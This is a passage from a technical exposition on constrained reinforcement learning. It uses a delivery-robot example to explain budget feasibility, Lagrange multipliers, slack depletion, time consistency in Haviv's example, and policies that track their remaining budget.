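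Across its tasks, *Saute RL* found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian methods converged on the Reacher task. This does not directly contradict Stooke and colleagues, whose main measure was the total violation accumulated over training, which oscillation increases. But it suggests that damping the Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee lower harm on a new task.

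## When can no policy meet the budget from the start?

Most guarantees for Lagrangian and primal-dual methods assume that some policy meets the budget. For the delivery robot, this assumption fails when the budget is below 0.5, because ten careful deliveries break 0.5 things on average and the robot has no safer way to work. A primal-dual loop does not clearly show that the assumption has failed, because it keeps raising the penalty on harm just as it would for a budget that is merely hard to meet. A designer therefore needs a separate test of whether any policy can meet the budget.

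### Testing a single expected limit

The least future cost, V_C\*, is the smallest expected cost any policy can achieve from a given state onward. With one expected limit, d, no policy can meet the budget if the least future cost from the start exceeds d. Otherwise, the problem is feasible because the policy that attains the least future cost meets the budget.

Computing V_C\* doesn't involve the reward at all. The designer treats cost as the only quantity to minimise, which gives an ordinary MDP, and works backwards from the last step:

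V_C\*(s, t) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_C\*(s′, t + 1) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V_C\* is zero once the run has ended. Each careful delivery adds 0.05, so the robot's least future cost is 0.05 with one delivery left and 0.5 with ten. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, shows that the work grows in proportion to HS²A for runs of H steps with S states and A actions. With 50 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, that is about five million operations, which a laptop finishes in moments.

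If the starting state varies, the average of V_C\* over starting states must be at most d. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) states this condition. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries on half of its days and four on the others. Its least future cost is 0.5 on the long days and 0.2 on the short ones, or 0.35 on average. A budget of 0.4 is then feasible, although the robot's expected cost is above 0.4 on every long day.

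A fixed budget can become infeasible when the environment changes. Brahmanage and Kumar tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and sometimes moved in a direction it had not chosen. They used linear programming to compute the best policy exactly. When the agent's intended moves succeeded too rarely, no policy met the budget and the solver returned no solution. Similarly, if wet floors raised the delivery robot's risk of a breakage on a careful delivery from 5% to 13%, its lowest possible expected cost would rise to 1.3, above the budget of 1.25.

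When the transition probabilities are unknown, a reinforcement learning algorithm can estimate V_C\* by minimising cost alone. But the cost of a learned policy is only an upper bound on V_C\*, since a policy with lower cost may exist. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes failures caused by poor training from those caused by a badly designed constraint. In its emergency-braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps drove the car into a state from which it could not avoid a violation. Training for 10,000 steps largely fixed the problem, which suggests the constraint was not the main cause.

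### The best reward as the budget tightens

For the robot, P(d), the best reward available with budget d, is 30 when d is 2 or more. Between 2 and 0.5 it falls linearly, with P(d) = 10 + 13.3(d − 0.5). Below 0.5 no policy is feasible, so P(d) has no value. Paternain and colleagues set it to minus infinity there, which keeps the function concave over all budgets. The best reward is still 10 at a budget of exactly 0.5, so it is little help in predicting that no policy can meet a budget of 0.49.

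The slope of the curve can give more warning. Because P is concave, each further cut in the budget reduces reward by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. As the budget shrinks, the agent first gives up the risks that earn the least reward for their harm, then more valuable ones. The slope, λ\*, is the reward lost per unit cut from the budget, and it stays the same or rises as the budget approaches the least cost.

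Strict feasibility (also called Slater's condition) puts an upper bound on λ\*, which also loosens as the budget d approaches the least expected cost. The bound is inversely proportional to the margin ζ, which is at most d minus the least expected cost. If the total reward of every policy lies within a range of width R, λ\* is at most R/ζ. The robot's total reward is between 10 and 30, so R is 20. With the largest possible margin, the bound is about 27 at a budget of 1.25, 200 at 0.6 and 2,000 at 0.51. The true value of λ\* is 13.3 at all three budgets because the robot's curve is straight, so R/ζ can be far larger than λ\*.

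*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm chose one of six controllers to bring a small drone to a height of one metre. Before each flight, the algorithm saw the drone's starting state and payload. The loss was the tracking error, and the budget limited the overshoot, which is how far the drone rose above its target. Always choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot gave an average of about 0.44 cm, so no lower budget was feasible. Ignoring overshoot when choosing gave an average of about 2 cm.

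| | Budget of 2 cm | Budget of 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the best policy within the budget | 0.116 | 0.292 |
| Optimal multiplier | 0.11 | 6.04 |
| Regret after 20,000 flights | 2 | 104 |

Regret is how much more total loss the learner incurs than the best policy within the budget would have. Near the minimum, avoiding a little more overshoot meant giving up about 55 times as much performance as it did at 2 cm. The multiplier was still far below its theoretical bound of about 350 at the tighter budget. Each flight involved only one decision, so the experiment doesn't show how the multiplier behaves when early choices affect later ones.

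Pandit and colleagues capped the multiplier at twice the theoretical bound. In a second simulation, the algorithm chose thermostat schedules for a building. The optimal multiplier was 0.31, and when they also tried a cap of 0.1, discomfort stayed at almost three times its budget for the whole run, although the budget was feasible. A higher cap avoids this failure but makes their algorithm explore more, which raises the loss. The cap of about 700 is therefore part of the reason regret was high at 0.5 cm.

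### Why a small margin needs more data

A learner that must not exceed the budget needs more data as the margin ζ shrinks. If it can estimate a policy's cumulative harm only to within Δ, it must aim for a budget of d − Δ to be sure of complying. This gives up about λ\*Δ of reward, which can be as much as RΔ/ζ, so keeping the loss below ε requires Δ to be no more than about εζ/R. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed grows as R²/(ε²ζ²).

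*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable in the worst case. Tightening the robot's budget from 1.25 to 0.6 cuts the margin ζ from 0.75 to 0.1, which multiplies the worst-case data requirement by about 56. The factor disappears if the final policy may go slightly over budget, and learning then takes about as much data as it would with no constraint, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026).

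### What an impossible budget does to the multiplier

With a budget of 0.4, the robot's Lagrangian is

L = 10 + 2n − λ(0.5 + 0.15n − 0.4) = 10 − 0.1λ + n(2 − 0.15λ).

Once λ exceeds 13.3, the best response is to make every delivery carefully, and the dual function is D(λ) = 10 − 0.1λ. Even the most careful robot is 0.1 over budget, so D falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in λ, reaching −90 at λ = 1,000 and continuing down without limit. In a feasible problem, D can't fall below the best feasible reward. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the general rule that if the dual is unbounded, the original problem is infeasible.

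The designer can prove that the budget is infeasible without waiting for λ to become very large. Every policy earns the robot at least 10. At λ = 13, D(λ) is 30 − 1.6 × 13 = 9.2, so any feasible policy would have to earn at most 9.2. No policy earns that little, so the budget is infeasible. This proof requires the exact maximum of the Lagrangian. A learner that finds only a mediocre policy at λ = 13 gets a number below D(13), and that number could be under 10 even if some policy met the budget.

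In the primal-dual loop with step size η = 2, the multiplier λ starts at zero and the robot makes every delivery fast. These deliveries exceed the budget by 1.6, so λ rises by 3.2 a round and reaches 16 after five rounds. The robot then switches to careful deliveries, but λ still rises by 0.2 a round, reaching 215 after a thousand rounds, and keeps rising. The robot in this idealised loop still follows its safest policy. If the budget were exactly 0.5, λ would stop rising once the robot switched to careful deliveries. Every multiplier above 13.3 would then be optimal, so strict feasibility is needed to bound the set of optimal multipliers.

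A growing multiplier causes more trouble when the policy is a neural network. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video game characters and found that a very large multiplier produces very large policy updates, which destabilise learning. They rescale the multipliers and the reward weight to add up to one. This keeps the updates manageable, but if a violation persists, the reward weight shrinks and the agent has little incentive to improve at its task. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, also link infeasible constraints to unstable training in robots that learn by copying demonstrations.

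A multiplier can keep rising even when the budget is feasible. Roy and colleagues saw very large values when the agent took a long time to discover the required behaviour. When a multiplier keeps rising, the designer can train the agent to minimise cost alone. If the resulting policy is within budget, the budget is feasible and the problem was in the original training. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses a separate multiplier for each state and proves that the multiplier grows to infinity in states from which no policy can meet the limit, so comparing multipliers across states can suggest which starting states are infeasible.

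### Limits that conflict with each other

With several budgets, it is not enough to check that each one is at least the lowest total achievable for it, because no single policy may meet them all. Suppose a fast delivery takes 6 minutes and a careful one 12, and the company wants the round to take at most 90 minutes on average. A robot that makes n fast deliveries takes 120 − 6n minutes, so it needs n ≥ 5. If the breakage budget is 1.1, it also needs 0.5 + 0.15n ≤ 1.1, which means n ≤ 4. The robot can meet the time limit if every delivery is fast and the breakage limit if every delivery is careful, but it can't meet both limits on the same round.

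One can prove the conflict by combining the two costs. If each breakage counts as 40 minutes, the combined cost of any policy is

40(0.5 + 0.15n) + (120 − 6n) = 140 minutes.

The combined budget is 40 × 1.1 + 90 = 134. Every policy exceeds this by 6 minutes and so breaks at least one of the limits. Whenever limits on expected totals conflict in a problem with finitely many states and actions, some set of non-negative weights proves it by making the lowest achievable combined total larger than the combined budget. A linear program can find these weights. In the primal-dual loop, 40 times the multiplier on breakages plus the multiplier on minutes rises by at least 6η every round, so at least one multiplier grows without bound.

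Unused budget can also offset a violation in the Lagrangian while the multipliers adjust, because the agent is rewarded for staying under a limit. An all-fast robot finishes 30 minutes early. With a multiplier of 1 per minute, it receives a bonus of 30, which outweighs the penalty for 0.9 excess breakages until the breakage multiplier passes about 33. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) identifies this compensation between constraints as one reason multipliers are harder to bound in general than for simple resource budgets.

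Bounding all the multipliers together requires a single policy that meets every limit with a margin. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves that if some policy has a margin of at least φ on every limit, the optimal multipliers add up to at most 1/φ, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Having a different policy with a margin for each limit is not enough. If the breakage budget is 1.25 instead of 1.1, the robot can meet either limit alone with a comfortable margin, but it can meet both only by making exactly five fast deliveries on average, which leaves no margin on either.

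Failure to find a policy that meets every limit does not prove that the limits conflict. Roy and colleagues required a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. They tried 343 combinations of fixed penalties, and none produced a policy that met all three requirements and also did the task well. But they searched only fixed penalties, and even perfectly chosen fixed penalties can miss feasible policies.

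### How the kind of limit moves the threshold

The same robot needs a very different budget if the limit applies to individual runs. Careful deliveries are still its safest choice under each of these limits:

| What the budget limits | Smallest budget the robot can meet |
|---|---|
| Average breakages over runs | 0.5 |
| Breakages in at least 90% of runs | 1 |
| Breakages in at least 99% of runs | 3 |
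| Breakages in every possible run | 10 |

The last figure is 10 because all ten careful deliveries in a run might break something. This happens in about one run in ten trillion, but an almost-sure limit counts every run with positive probability. The wet floors raise the expected threshold from 0.5 to 1.3 but leave the almost-sure threshold at 10, because the almost-sure threshold depends on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely. A backward recursion similar to the one for V_C\* computes it. A designer who models rare accidents as possible at every step may therefore find that no useful almost-sure budget is feasible.

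McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime limit, the best reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the robot may refuse deliveries, even a budget of zero is feasible. With an anytime budget of 0.99, it can't risk a single breakage, so it must refuse every delivery and earns nothing. With a budget of 1, it can work until the first breakage and earns about 13.4. The slope of the reward curve doesn't help predict such a jump, because the curve is flat on both sides of it.

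### When checking feasibility is itself hard

Backward induction quickly determines whether any policy can meet a single limit on the expected cost or on the cost of every run. For several limits on expected cost, linear programming does the same if the agent may randomise. If the policy must be deterministic, finding a feasible one is NP-hard with as few as two limits, as McMahan notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Allowing randomisation removes this difficulty only for limits on expected cost. With even a single chance constraint, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, according to McMahan's 2024 paper.

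Suppose the robot carries four parcels weighing 3, 5, 6 and 10 kg, and takes each one either along a street or across a lawn. Each parcel adds its weight to a noise total if it goes by the street or a wear total if it goes across the lawn, and each total has a budget of 12. The weights add up to 24, so the robot can meet both budgets only by splitting them into equal halves, which is impossible with these weights. Tossing a fair coin for each parcel gives an average of 12 on both totals, so the budgets can be met in expectation. They can't be met on every run, because every split exceeds one of the budgets. Checking whether budgets can be met on every run is hard in general, because deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split equally is NP-hard.

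Allowing a small overshoot makes the problem much easier. McMahan's 2025 algorithm takes an allowance ε and runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of limits. It either reports correctly that no feasible policy exists or returns a policy that exceeds each budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. For chance constraints, the permitted probability of going over budget also rises by ε. With an allowance of 1 kg, the robot can carry the 3 and 10 kg loads on one route and the 5 and 6 kg loads on the other, for totals of 13 and 11 kg. The algorithm can therefore return a policy even when no policy meets the original budgets.

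## How does a budget that could be met become impossible to meet later?

A budget of 1.25 is easily feasible when the delivery robot sets out, because ten careful deliveries break 0.5 things on average. If the robot breaks something on its first delivery, 0.25 of the budget remains, but the nine remaining deliveries will break 0.45 things on average even if the robot is careful. The remaining budget is then less than V_C\*, the least expected future cost, so the slack is negative and no policy can keep the expected future cost within the budget.

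### The feasible set for a remaining budget

For a remaining budget δ, the feasible set S(δ) contains every state whose least future cost is at most δ:

S(δ) = { s : V_C\*(s) ≤ δ }.

The state here includes the number of steps left. Within each state, some actions fit the remaining budget and others may not. Let Q_C\*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a now and following the least-cost policy afterwards. The feasible actions are

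A(s, δ) = { a : Q_C\*(s, a) ≤ δ }.

These definitions come from Brahmanage and Kumar, who also prove that every state in the feasible set has at least one feasible action. This holds because V_C\*(s) is the smallest value of Q_C\*(s, a) over the available actions, so if V_C\*(s) is at most δ, the action with that smallest value is feasible.

If δ′ is smaller than δ, any state whose least future cost is at most δ′ also has a least future cost below δ, so S(δ′) lies inside S(δ). The same argument applies to the set of actions that fit the budget in each state. As the remaining budget falls, both sets can therefore only lose members. Within a state, the actions with the highest expected cost drop out first, and the state drops out when its least-cost action exceeds the budget.

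With m deliveries left, the robot's minimum expected future harm is 0.05m, and making the next delivery fast raises that minimum to 0.05m + 0.15.

| Remaining budget δ | Deliveries left for which some policy fits | Deliveries left for which the next may be fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| 0.50 | up to 10 | up to 7 |
| 0.25 | up to 5 | up to 2 |
| 0.10 | up to 2 | none |

One breakage leaves the robot with 0.25 of budget. If it happens within the first four deliveries, at least six deliveries remain, and six careful deliveries need 0.30, so no policy can meet the budget. If the robot has broken exactly one thing by the end of the fifth delivery, the remaining five need 0.25, exactly what is left. A robot that breaks something on its second delivery is therefore outside the feasible set until it finishes its fifth, when it re-enters if it has broken nothing else.

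Runs often leave the feasible set. If the robot makes its five fast deliveries first, the chance of a breakage in the first four deliveries is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Even a robot that makes every delivery carefully has a breakage that early in about 19% of runs. Both policies still meet the original budget, which limits only the average over runs.

### How slack changes from step to step

The average change in slack follows from the definitions alone when costs are undiscounted. Let bₜ be the remaining budget before step t, and let σₜ = bₜ − V_C\*(sₜ) be the slack. If the agent incurs a cost cₜ at that step, the remaining budget becomes bₜ − cₜ, so

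σₜ₊₁ − σₜ = V_C\*(sₜ) − cₜ − V_C\*(sₜ₊₁).

Now average over everything that might happen after the agent takes action aₜ. The expected value of cₜ + V_C\*(sₜ₊₁) is Q_C\*(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of Q_C\*. Therefore

E[σₜ₊₁ − σₜ] = −( Q_C\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V_C\*(sₜ) ).

The bracketed term is the extra expected cost of the chosen action compared with the least-cost action. It is never negative, so no action can raise slack on average.

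A delivery without a breakage raises the robot's slack by 0.05, because one fewer delivery remains. A breakage lowers it by 0.95. On average, a careful delivery leaves slack unchanged (0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0), and a fast one lowers it by 0.15 (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.15).

Adding up these changes shows that a policy meets the expected budget if its extra expected costs total no more than the slack at the start. This is because the least future cost is zero at the end of a run, so the final slack is the unused budget. The robot starts with slack of 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, enough for five fast deliveries at 0.15 each.

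### Depletion by choice and by bad luck

The derivation splits every change in slack into two parts. The part due to choice is minus the extra expected cost of the action. The part due to luck is the rest, which averages zero whatever the agent does. Suppose one robot makes its first three deliveries fast, another makes them carefully, and each breaks something on the third:

| | Three fast deliveries | Three careful deliveries |
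|---|---|---|
| Slack at the start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Change due to choice | −0.45 | 0 |
| Change due to luck | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| Slack after the third delivery | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Both robots have 0.25 of their budget left and need 0.35. With average luck, the fast robot would still have slack of 0.30. The careful robot did not choose to give up any slack, so a better policy could not have lowered its risk of running short, though a larger budget or a safer way of working could have.

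In a deterministic environment, an agent that always takes feasible actions never leaves the feasible set. Brahmanage and Kumar note that subtracting each cost from the budget no longer guarantees this when outcomes are random, because the least future cost at the next state can be higher than its average. They propose a different update that, without discounting, reduces the slack only by the part due to the agent's choice. After a breakage on a first fast delivery, this update would give a remaining budget of 1.05, although only 0.25 of the actual budget is left.

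### When the least future cost rises

Slack can also fall while the remaining budget stays the same. Suppose the robot has made three deliveries without a breakage, so it has 1.25 left and needs 0.35 for the other seven. It then takes a shortcut through a door that locks behind it and enters a gallery full of glass, where even a careful delivery breaks 0.2 things on average. Seven deliveries now need 1.4, and the slack drops from 0.90 to −0.15 before anything has broken. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes a similar distinction for limits that apply at each moment. A state can satisfy every limit now and still lead to a violation later, for instance because the system's motors or brakes are too weak to correct its course in time.

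The derivation counts the whole expected cost of an irreversible step when the agent takes it. Entering the gallery adds an expected cost of 1.4 − 0.35 = 1.05, so it is never feasible at this point. A designer who checks only the cost incurred at each step would miss this. If somebody pushes the robot through the door, the derivation attributes the same drop in slack to chance.

A longer horizon has a similar effect. Each extra delivery adds at least 0.05 to the least future cost, so at the start the company could add up to 15 deliveries before the budget became infeasible. But the optimal policy is designed to use all the slack. After five fast deliveries and one breakage, the slack is zero, and one extra delivery makes the remaining budget impossible to meet.

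A change in the environment can also make a budget impossible to meet, especially for an agent that has already used most of it. If the floors become wet after the fifth delivery and the risk of a careful delivery rises from 5% to 13%, the last five deliveries need a budget of 0.65 instead of 0.25. A robot that has broken nothing still has 0.60 to spare, but a robot with one breakage is 0.40 short.

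Sometimes only the designer's estimates change. If new data put the risk of a careful delivery at 6% rather than 5%, a robot with 0.25 of its budget left and five deliveries to go needs 0.30. Unlike wet floors, this correction also applies to past deliveries, so the original plan was riskier than the designer thought. A late repair bill can have the same effect if it shows that a breakage counted as 1 should have counted as 1.2.

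A designer can allow for such errors by lowering the limit, just as for sampling error. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies agents that cannot see the full state and plan with an approximate model instead. If the designer lowers the limit by the largest possible error in the model's expected costs, the true margin of strict feasibility must be more than twice that error, because lowering the limit reduces the margin by that amount and the model may overstate the cost of the safest policy by as much again. The robot's margin is 0.75 at a budget of 1.25, so the error in expected breakages can be up to about 0.37. At a budget of 0.6 the margin is 0.1, so the error must stay below 0.05.

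### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv's 1996 paper *On constrained Markov decision processes* describes a limit that becomes tighter because something did not happen, whereas in the earlier cases the agent's situation worsened because of something that happened during its own run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example in full.

The process starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it moves into chain 1, a group of states it can never leave, and with probability 0.5 it moves to state y. The agent makes its only decision in y, where action a leads permanently to chain 2 and action b to chain 3. Some states in each chain are bad, and the agent must keep the expected share of time in bad states to at most 0.125.

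| Destination | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | by chance | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chain 2 | action a | 10 | at most 0.05 |
| Chain 3 | action b | 20 | 0.1 |

From x, action b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit of 0.125, so the agent must plan to take action a. If the process had started in y with the same limit, action b would be allowed, because its share would be only 0.1, and it would earn twice as much as action a. The policy that is optimal from x is therefore not optimal from y, even though it can reach y. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach.

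Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the limit at y. Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected share, which leaves 0.025 of the original 0.125. The process reaches y only half the time, so the limit there can be 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. They call this new limit the residual constraint and describe the 0.075 difference from the original limit as spent on the way from x to y. Under the new limit, action b is infeasible at y and action a is optimal from both states. They prove that an adjusted limit like this exists at every state the optimal policy can reach, provided the policy satisfies a standard set of optimality conditions.

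The agent in y has spent no time in a bad state. Its limit is tighter because the process might have gone to chain 1, where the agent could not have done anything about the harm.

### A lottery winner with no effective limit

The same arithmetic can make a limit far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wins a lottery with a small probability ε and wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. A loser is broke 20% of the time after saving and 40% after buying a yacht, so the loser must save, at least when ε is very small. A winner can save the money or squander it.

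Losers use less than their limit, and the repair passes the difference to the winners. The residual limit for a winner is

(0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε)) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit is 10.2, which would allow the winner to be broke 1,020% of the time. No one can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit has no effect, and squandering is optimal because it brings more enjoyment. The limit is this high because winning is so unlikely that what the winner does hardly affects the average, even though the winner has no more room for risk in practice than anyone else.

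In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) give a numerical example of a similar problem. The chance of winning is 0.1, and the limit of 0.3 now applies to the probability of bankruptcy.

| Situation | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Loss | squander | 20 | 0.4 |
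| Loss | save | 10 | 0.2 |

They adjust the limit after each event by the change in expected future risk under the optimal plan. This keeps the gap between limit and risk constant, so a plan feasible at the start stays feasible. They report that the optimal plan is then to save in both cases, for an expected satisfaction of 12. But by their own figures, squandering only after a win gives a satisfaction of 14, with a bankruptcy probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the 0.3 limit. Adjusting the limit makes the plan consistent over time, but the winner still squanders the money. Saving in both cases would be optimal if the limit applied separately to winners and losers.

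### Should a limit depend on what can no longer happen?

Economists and control theorists discuss these examples as questions of time consistency, a term they use in two ways. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a problem time consistent if the plan made at the first step is still optimal when the decision maker solves the problem again later. They show that consistency depends on the information the policy uses. When the limit is on an expected value, a policy based only on the current state is generally inconsistent, and they call keeping the same limit at every later date a "naive" modelling choice.

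Letting the policy depend on the whole probability distribution of the state restores consistency, but that distribution is usually too large to compute with. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, replace it with one number for each constraint, the current limit. The limit rises when an outcome is worse than expected and falls when it is better, with an average change of zero. Under the robot's five-and-five plan, a breakage on the first delivery raises the limit on the day's total from 1.25 to 2.05, and a clean delivery lowers it to 1.05. Either way, the other nine deliveries may break 1.05 things on average, as planned.

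The 2022 paper also shows that a fixed Lagrange multiplier does not generally make the plan consistent. For the robot, the correct penalty per breakage is 13.3 with ten deliveries and a limit of 1.25, but zero with only four deliveries left and the same limit.

There are thus at least three possible limits for the robot's last nine deliveries after a fast first one:

| Rule | Limit after a breakage | Limit after no breakage | Expected total for the day |
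|---|---|---|---|
| Start again with the original limit | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Keep to the original plan | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Subtract the harm already done | 0.25 (infeasible) | 1.25 | 1.29 |

The last column assumes that the robot uses its whole limit where it can and makes every delivery carefully where no policy can meet the limit. Subtracting actual harm exceeds the original budget on average, even though it looks like the strictest rule. After a clean first delivery, the robot uses the budget it saved, but after a breakage it cannot cut its future cost below 0.45. Brahmanage and Kumar warn that switching to the most conservative policy after leaving the feasible set does not guarantee that the agent meets its original expected limit.

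Alexander Shapiro defined time consistency differently in 2009. As Chong and colleagues quote him, decisions "should not depend on scenarios which we already know cannot happen in the future". By this standard, the residual limit of 0.05 is itself the problem, because the only reason for it is a chain that the process can no longer enter. Haviv held the same view and attributed the problem to the form of the constraint.

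Some recent work in reinforcement learning also aims for limits that hold from every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constraints at every state define safety more rigorously than the single average in a standard CMDP. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) seeks a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state, and finds that simple learning algorithms oscillate when learning one. Haviv's example shows how such demands can conflict. Action b is the best choice that satisfies a limit of 0.125 at y, but choosing it breaks the same limit at x.

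The right limit depends on who is responsible for the harm. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of Haviv's system. About 500 enter chain 1, and if all the others choose action b, the fleet spends 15% of its time in bad states. An operator who has promised 12.5% for the fleet needs the residual limit. Under that limit, the owner of a single copy in state y gives up half its reward because of harm that did not occur, and gets nothing in return, so Shapiro's definition is the better guide for this owner. The operator and the owner also differ on the lottery limit, because one winner in a hundred going broke hardly affects the fleet's average but matters a great deal to that winner.

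### Why a limit on every run does not settle Haviv's problem

Haviv proposed replacing the limit on expectation with a sample-path constraint, which requires a run to stay within the limit with probability 1. *On constrained Markov decision processes* states that this constraint does not violate Bellman's principle. If every run from x meets the limit, then every run that passes through y does too, so the limit needs no adjustment along the way. The constraint also removes the absurdity in the lottery example, because a winner who squanders the money exceeds the limit in that run, however unlikely the win was.

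In Haviv's own problem, however, half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states. That exceeds the 12.5% limit whatever the agent would have done in y, so no policy is feasible. According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv acknowledged this but offered no solution. The earlier theory of such constraints doesn't help, because *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), by Ross and Varadarajan, proves that a nearly optimal policy of a simple form exists, but only if some policy meets the constraint. Their previous paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), had already found that limits on expected averages and limits on every run lead to different policies in many problems, although they coincide in some classes.

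Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the harms that the agent's decisions can affect. Nothing the agent does in y changes whether the process enters chain 1, so they place no limit on chain 1 and apply the limit of 0.125 separately to chains 2 and 3. Action b is then feasible and optimal from both x and y. But the expected share of time in bad states is again 0.15, so the designer has given up the original limit on the total. The designer must also decide in advance which harms the agent controls. That is easy when there is one decision, but harder for the delivery robot, whose breakages depend partly on its speed and partly on chance.

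## How does a policy take account of the budget it has left?

Remembering what it has broken doesn't help the robot when the limit is on the average, but when every run must stay within a hard budget, a robot without that memory can lose most of the reward. Castellano and colleagues show this with a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same choice. Going right ends the run. With a hard budget of d units, the best plan is to go left d times and then right.

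A policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow this plan. The state is the same on every visit, so the policy must go left with the same probability p each time. If p is above zero, there is some chance of going left d + 1 times in a row, which an almost-sure limit does not allow. The only feasible policy of this kind therefore always goes right and earns nothing.

The delivery robot has the same difficulty. Suppose it has ten delivery slots, can wait instead of delivering (which earns nothing and breaks nothing), and has a hard budget of one breakage. If it tracks only which slot it is in, it can deliver in only one, because any two deliveries might both end in a breakage. It makes one fast delivery and earns 3. A robot that also tracks whether it has broken anything can earn about 13.4.

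### Why a smaller average limit is no substitute

A low limit on average damage can be set without tracking the budget, but individual runs can still exceed the budget. In the left-or-right problem, the best memoryless policy for an average limit of c goes left with probability c/(1 + c). At c = 5, it does five units of damage on average but exceeds five in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of runs. Lowering c to 1 cuts that share to 1.6% and the average reward to 1. The share stays above zero for every positive c, and c = 0 earns nothing. A policy that tracks its budget earns d, and d can be any size, so the loss from using a smaller average limit has no upper bound. McMahan and Zhu prove a general result of this kind for anytime constraints.

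In this problem the hard limit does not lower the average reward. If going left does damage only 60% of the time, a hard limit of 5 and an average limit of 5 both allow an average reward of 5/0.6, or about 8.3, because the agent can keep going left until it has used its whole budget, however long that takes. The delivery robot, by contrast, has only ten slots, and in about 11% of runs it finishes them without breaking anything, so part of its budget goes unused.

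### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget b to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by one with each unit of damage, whether from a bad choice or bad luck. The same place now counts as two different states when two units are left and when none are, and the policy can choose a different action in each.

They prove that a policy needs no other information about the past. Their proof adds a failure signal, which equals 1 if damage occurs when b is already zero and 0 otherwise. The signal is never negative, so it stays at zero with probability 1 exactly when its expected total is zero. The hard limit is therefore equivalent to a limit on an expected total, and classical theory shows that policies under such limits need no memory beyond the state. The resulting problem is larger, with d + 1 copies of every original state.

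### The smallest budget that guarantees safety

Some actions are unsafe even though they do no immediate damage, because they lead to places where damage is unavoidable. To rule them out, Castellano and colleagues compute k\*(s, a), the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the limit:

k\*(s, a) = max [ D(s, a, s′) + minₐ′ k\*(s′, a′) ],

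where the maximum runs over every next state s′ that has a positive probability, and D(s, a, s′) is 1 if that step can do damage and 0 if it cannot. The recursion resembles the one for the least future cost V_C\*, with the worst possible outcome in place of the average. A policy over the enlarged states is feasible exactly when it never takes an action whose k\* exceeds the remaining budget. The designer can delete those actions and maximise reward over the rest as in any ordinary MDP.

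The recursion has infinitely many solutions, since adding the same number to every k\* leaves both sides equal. In the left-or-right problem, the correct values are 1 for left and 0 for right, but 8 and 7 also satisfy the equation and would rule out going left with a remaining budget of less than eight units. Castellano and colleagues start from zero everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After n rounds, each value is the smallest budget that covers the worst damage of the next n steps. The values can only rise and never exceed the true minimum budget, so they converge to the smallest solution, k\*, whereas starting from 7 everywhere would give 8 and 7.

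Since k\* depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are, it takes relatively little data to learn. With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of trials needed for each action in each state is

(1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ),

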